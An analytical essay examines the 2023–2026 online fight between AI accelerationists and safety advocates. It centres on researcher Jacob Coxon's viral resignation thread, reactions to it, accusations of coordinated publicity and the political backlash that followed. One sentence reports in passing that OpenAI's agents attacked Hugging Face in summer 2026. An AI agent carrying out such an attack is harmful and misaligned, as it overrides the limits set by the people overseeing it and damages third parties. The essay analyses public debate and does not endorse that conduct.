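Press coverage of e/acc also publicized its opponents, though usually under names that e/acc preferred. Roose wrote that accelerationists wanted "no guardrails or gatekeepers standing in the way of innovation". By the end of 2023, the usual names for those gatekeepers were "doomers" and "decels", though accelerationists also used harsher ones, including "psyops" and "basically terrorists". Many people must have first heard of existential risk from AI as a concern that accelerationists rejected.

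That was a poor introduction, but safety advocates may still have gained from it. Few newspapers would have explained the advocates' fears to general readers that month without a fight to report. The coverage wasn't always kind to accelerationists either, as Roose's article introduced the movement as "eccentric".

It is much harder to find people e/acc persuaded. The October 2023 survey of AI researchers can't show a shift toward wanting faster progress, because nobody had asked the same question before e/acc existed. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, the movement's main demand was still unpopular with the American public after four years.

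### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who was worried about AI, drew the largest burst of attention in the debate, and he didn't use a meme. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

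The thread is blunt, but it has no jokes, pictures or nicknames, and Coxon never mentions accelerationists or doomers. He predicts that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, and he insists that the people building them sincerely believe the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He says these people don't stop because many at OpenAI haven't really absorbed what is at stake, while those at Anthropic have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they have to get there first.

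He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He is hopeful that American companies can agree to slow down, but thinks preventing a global race may take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post he asks researchers at the companies whether they want to go along with it "because 'it's happening anyway'".

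Safety advocates who worry about tone could accept this accusation, because Coxon condemns what the companies are doing but gives a fairly sympathetic account of why they are doing it. The thread isn't even especially catchy, since few people outside the industry would know what a "superintelligent RL run" is.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread at 169 million views by September 13, and Johnston put it at 173 million on September 25. Nearly all of the views therefore came in the first five days. One person can account for several views, and a view requires only that the post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read all seven posts must be far lower. Even so, it had roughly 250 times as many views as the thread in which Helen Toner used the shoggoth.

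The press picked up the story within hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied, "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

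Politicians responded almost as quickly. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress were soon calling for action, and that Andy Burnham spoke of "risks to national security" at Prime Minister's Questions in Britain. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and that weekend he published his essay calling for a slowdown.

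The technology news site The Information still used one of the labels, headlining a newsletter *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, although Coxon had avoided the vocabulary of the two camps.

### What the thread implies about style

Coxon's thread drew attention to existential risk without memes or insults, which is good evidence that they aren't necessary. It is much weaker evidence that a plain style works better, because people post plain, serious warnings about AI every day and hardly anyone reads them.

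Comparing Coxon's resignation with an earlier one shows that style can explain little of the attention. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, quit in 2024 and also criticized his employer in a plainly written thread. According to paddo, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views, which implies about 6 million for Leike's. Leike was the more senior researcher, and both threads were serious in tone, so something else must account for most of the gap. The most likely explanation is timing. By September 2026 AI systems were much more capable, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and the public was frightened.

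Coxon also gave up money to speak out. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his stock options, a decision Alexander thinks probably cost him millions of dollars. A sacrifice like this can make people take a warning seriously in a way that no drawing of a monster could, but only someone with a lot to lose can make it.

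Defenders of combative style have two reasonable replies. One is that Coxon did attack somebody, though without mockery. In his first post, he named two rich and powerful companies and accused them of endangering everyone. Most readers don't identify with AI companies, so this fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that posts about an opposing group spread furthest.

The other reply is that years of memes may have prepared the audience. Someone who had seen the shoggoth or heard people trade p(doom) figures would have understood Coxon's thread faster. Some of the first people to share it were also safety advocates who had built large followings with jokes and arguments on X. Nobody has measured how much this mattered. Researchers could test the effect of the memes by showing people the thread either alone or after a set of safety memes, then asking whether they believed it and wanted to share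 it.

### Whether people believed him

Attention rose among the general public. Johnston cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that the salience of AI, or how much it is on people's minds, increased more in one week than it had in the past year. Salience differs from concern, since someone who thinks the story is a hoax may still think about it constantly.

Other polls from around that time measured opinions, but not the thread's effect on them. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 16 that half of voters in a new survey thought AI was moving too fast. The higher AP-NORC figure from later that month doesn't establish an increase, because the two polls had different questions and different samples. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after a week of such warnings, but worry there could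 have been growing for months. To measure the thread's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same people the same question just before and just after September 8.

Some people followed the story closely without believing any of it. Andrew Sharp, who writes about technology as a relative outsider, complains in *Some of All Fears* (2026) that AI leaders are imposing their own anxiety on the rest of the world. He thinks that "some people are just crazy" and that the public should treat people at the frontier of AI as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

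That is name-calling, but he also argues that biological weapons are very hard to make, that several people have to approve a nuclear launch, and that banks keep backup records disconnected from the internet. He adds that Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought in 2019 that GPT-2, a model that now looks very weak, was too dangerous to release. These are fair points against particular scenarios and against trusting experts automatically. They do little to answer Coxon's central complaint that companies are building something they admit they don't know how to control.

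Sharp's reaction also shows that more attention can put people off. He says he was already "frustrated and exhausted" by the warnings before Coxon resigned, and another 173 million views give someone in that mood one more reason to stop listening.

### Whether the spread was coordinated

Within two days, critics were asking who had helped Coxon. Ough describes the argument of Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw the thread as the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer found that well-known "doomers" had shared it in the first minutes, when shares most influence the algorithm. He added that many of them get money from the same funders, including organizations backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are also investors in Anthropic. He found it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence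 at almost the same time.

Elon Musk replied to Thayer that people had been preparing "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" for a long time. A few days later he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. A person can dislike a publicity campaign and agree with its message, but few of the people who repeated Musk's psy op remark were trying to make that distinction.

The charge spread quickly. On September 10, Bolt (2026) raised doubts about the resignation for readers of the conservative site Townhall in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), himself an AI researcher, argues that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before joining either company. Goertzel had at first believed the story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed, and he still thinks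 Coxon's fear is sincere.

The most specific accusation came from Pirate Wires, whose founder, Mike Solana, had defended e/acc in 2023. According to its article *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), anonymous sources said a public relations firm called DEY., which represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source claimed the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's resignation. Coxon had earlier said he wasn't working with any outside organization.

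Accelerationists and conservatives weren't the only ones who were suspicious. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Émile Torres also writes of "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicize the resignation. Torres is a harsh critic of both accelerationists and doomers, and thinks they share the same strange dream of a posthuman utopia.

These critics make several different claims. Coxon's friends very likely did share his thread early, but that isn't very interesting, because people who agree with a post are usually the first to share it. Whether a firm booked his interviews matters more, because it bears on his honesty. If Pirate Wires is right and the firm was already working for him when he denied having outside help, he misled people. He may instead have hired help afterwards, which would be ordinary for someone whom many television producers suddenly wanted to interview.

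Neither claim shows that the warning was false or insincere. Coordination is also a poor explanation for the size of the response. Safety advocates had funders, friends and large accounts when Leike resigned too, and they presumably wanted people to read his thread just as much. If the same accounts shared both threads in the first few minutes, their help can't explain why one got 28 times as many views. Someone could check whether they did using the public record of who reposted what and when.

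Ough notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn would answer the charge about their investments by saying they put money into Anthropic to help steer it. That is hard to prove, but it is consistent with what they had funded for years. Alexander argues more broadly that people outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and that a plot to enrich the companies by frightening the public would be "incredibly dumb". He also points out that many people have given up jobs or money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in stock when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

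The critics' theories also conflict. Regulation can't both protect Anthropic's profits and destroy its industry, so the critics who believe in a corporate plot, those who fear "oblivion", or both must be wrong.

### The backlash

Tyler Johnston made the most detailed study of the attacks that followed. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and find dozens of accounts criticizing people who warn about AI. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had made all of these arguments before, but each became much more common right after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

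Johnston found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. These included the accounts of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three political groups that oppose most AI regulation: Leading The Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance For The Future. He also listed critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who regard fears about AI as industry hype.

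The study has serious limits. Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing this message, so his sample can't show how common the message was on X. The study's accuracy also depends on the AI tools and on his judgment of what counts as an attack. He is on the side of the people under attack, which might affect which accounts he noticed, though it doesn't make his counts wrong.

The spike may reflect a general rise in posting about AI rather than a campaign. Suppose a group of accounts normally posts about AI 100 times a day, and 10 of those posts attack safety advocates. Then a huge story breaks, and they post 500 times a day, with 50 attacks. The number of attacks has risen fivefold, but attacks are still a tenth of the total. A graph of the raw numbers would suggest a campaign, even if the accounts were only reacting to the news in their usual way. Comparing the attacks with the same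 accounts' other posts about AI would help distinguish the two.

Johnston and Thayer both found accounts with shared funders posting the same message at the same time. Thayer treats this as evidence of an organized warning, and Johnston as evidence of an organized backlash. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk, but argues that the charge of coordination applies equally to the people making it. Accepting this kind of evidence against only one side would be inconsistent. Like-minded people with the same donors will often post the same things in the same week, whether or not anyone tells them to.

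### The labels in national politics

The backlash brought the language of tech Twitter to the top of the American government. Johnston reports that the White House reposted a message from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

An account at the Department of Defense was now warning Americans about effective altruism, less than three years after a member of President Biden's cabinet had told a defense conference to beware of effective acceleration. Effective altruism, which e/acc set out to troll in 2022, had become a villain in national politics, though its association with Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud must have contributed. Accelerationists seem to have been better at spreading names for their opponents than their own name, since few of the attacks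 that Johnston describes include a call to support e/acc.

Pairing "doomer" with "woke" also makes the label partisan. Most voters can't tell from "doomer" alone whether they should agree, but Republicans take "woke" to mean that the doomers belong to the other party. Rathje and colleagues found that each word referring to the other side was associated with 99 percent more shares for politicians' posts, compared with 41 percent for news outlets' posts. Once concern about existential risk becomes a party matter, politicians have a strong incentive to keep attacking or defending it in those terms.

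Loud attacks have not made the backlash popular so far. Johnston thinks the effort "is working", and it clearly impressed the White House, but most Republicans in the September poll still thought AI was developing too quickly. The attacks may have done more to show officials and activists which side they were supposed to be on than to change voters' minds.

### What each side got

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" was the most serious argument in the backlash, because it concerns what a policy would do and doesn't depend on anyone's character. As Ough explains the argument, warnings frighten the public, the public demands rules, and the leading companies help write them. The rules then make developing new models so expensive that only those companies can afford it.

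Whether regulation would favor the leading AI companies depends on the rules. Requiring every developer to spend $50 million a year on safety tests would help the leaders, because a company with revenue of $20 billion could easily afford it, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would have to close. A limit on how quickly anyone can train models more powerful than today's would restrict only the leaders, because no one else is in a position to train them. It could still help them by reducing what they have to spend to outdo each other, but it would also give their rivals time to catch up. People who call any proposal to slow AI down "regulatory capture" overlook these differences between rules.

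By the autumn of 2026, both sides were relying on political spending as well as posts. This makes it even harder to tell what the style of anyone's tweets achieved, because politicians can learn what a well-funded political group wants directly from the group.

Safety advocates ended the year with far more attention than they had ever had, calls for regulation from many lawmakers, and support for a slowdown from the heads of several leading AI companies. Coxon's thread can't account for all of this. In July, two months before he resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for the means to pace development. But by early December, no federal law required any company to slow down, and Sanders's ban on superintelligence was still a proposal.

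Accelerationists had lost ground with the public and with the people who run the AI companies, but they had the president on their side. They also had the easier task of defending the status quo, and being unpopular hurts a movement much less when that is all it has to do. AI companies will keep building more powerful models unless somebody stops them, so accelerationists can get most of what they want by preventing new laws, while their opponents need Congress to pass one and a president to sign it.

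Among the people worried about AI, those who already had power gained the most. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon said and then, in paddo's words, "published a plan to keep building", and he still opposed a pause two months later.
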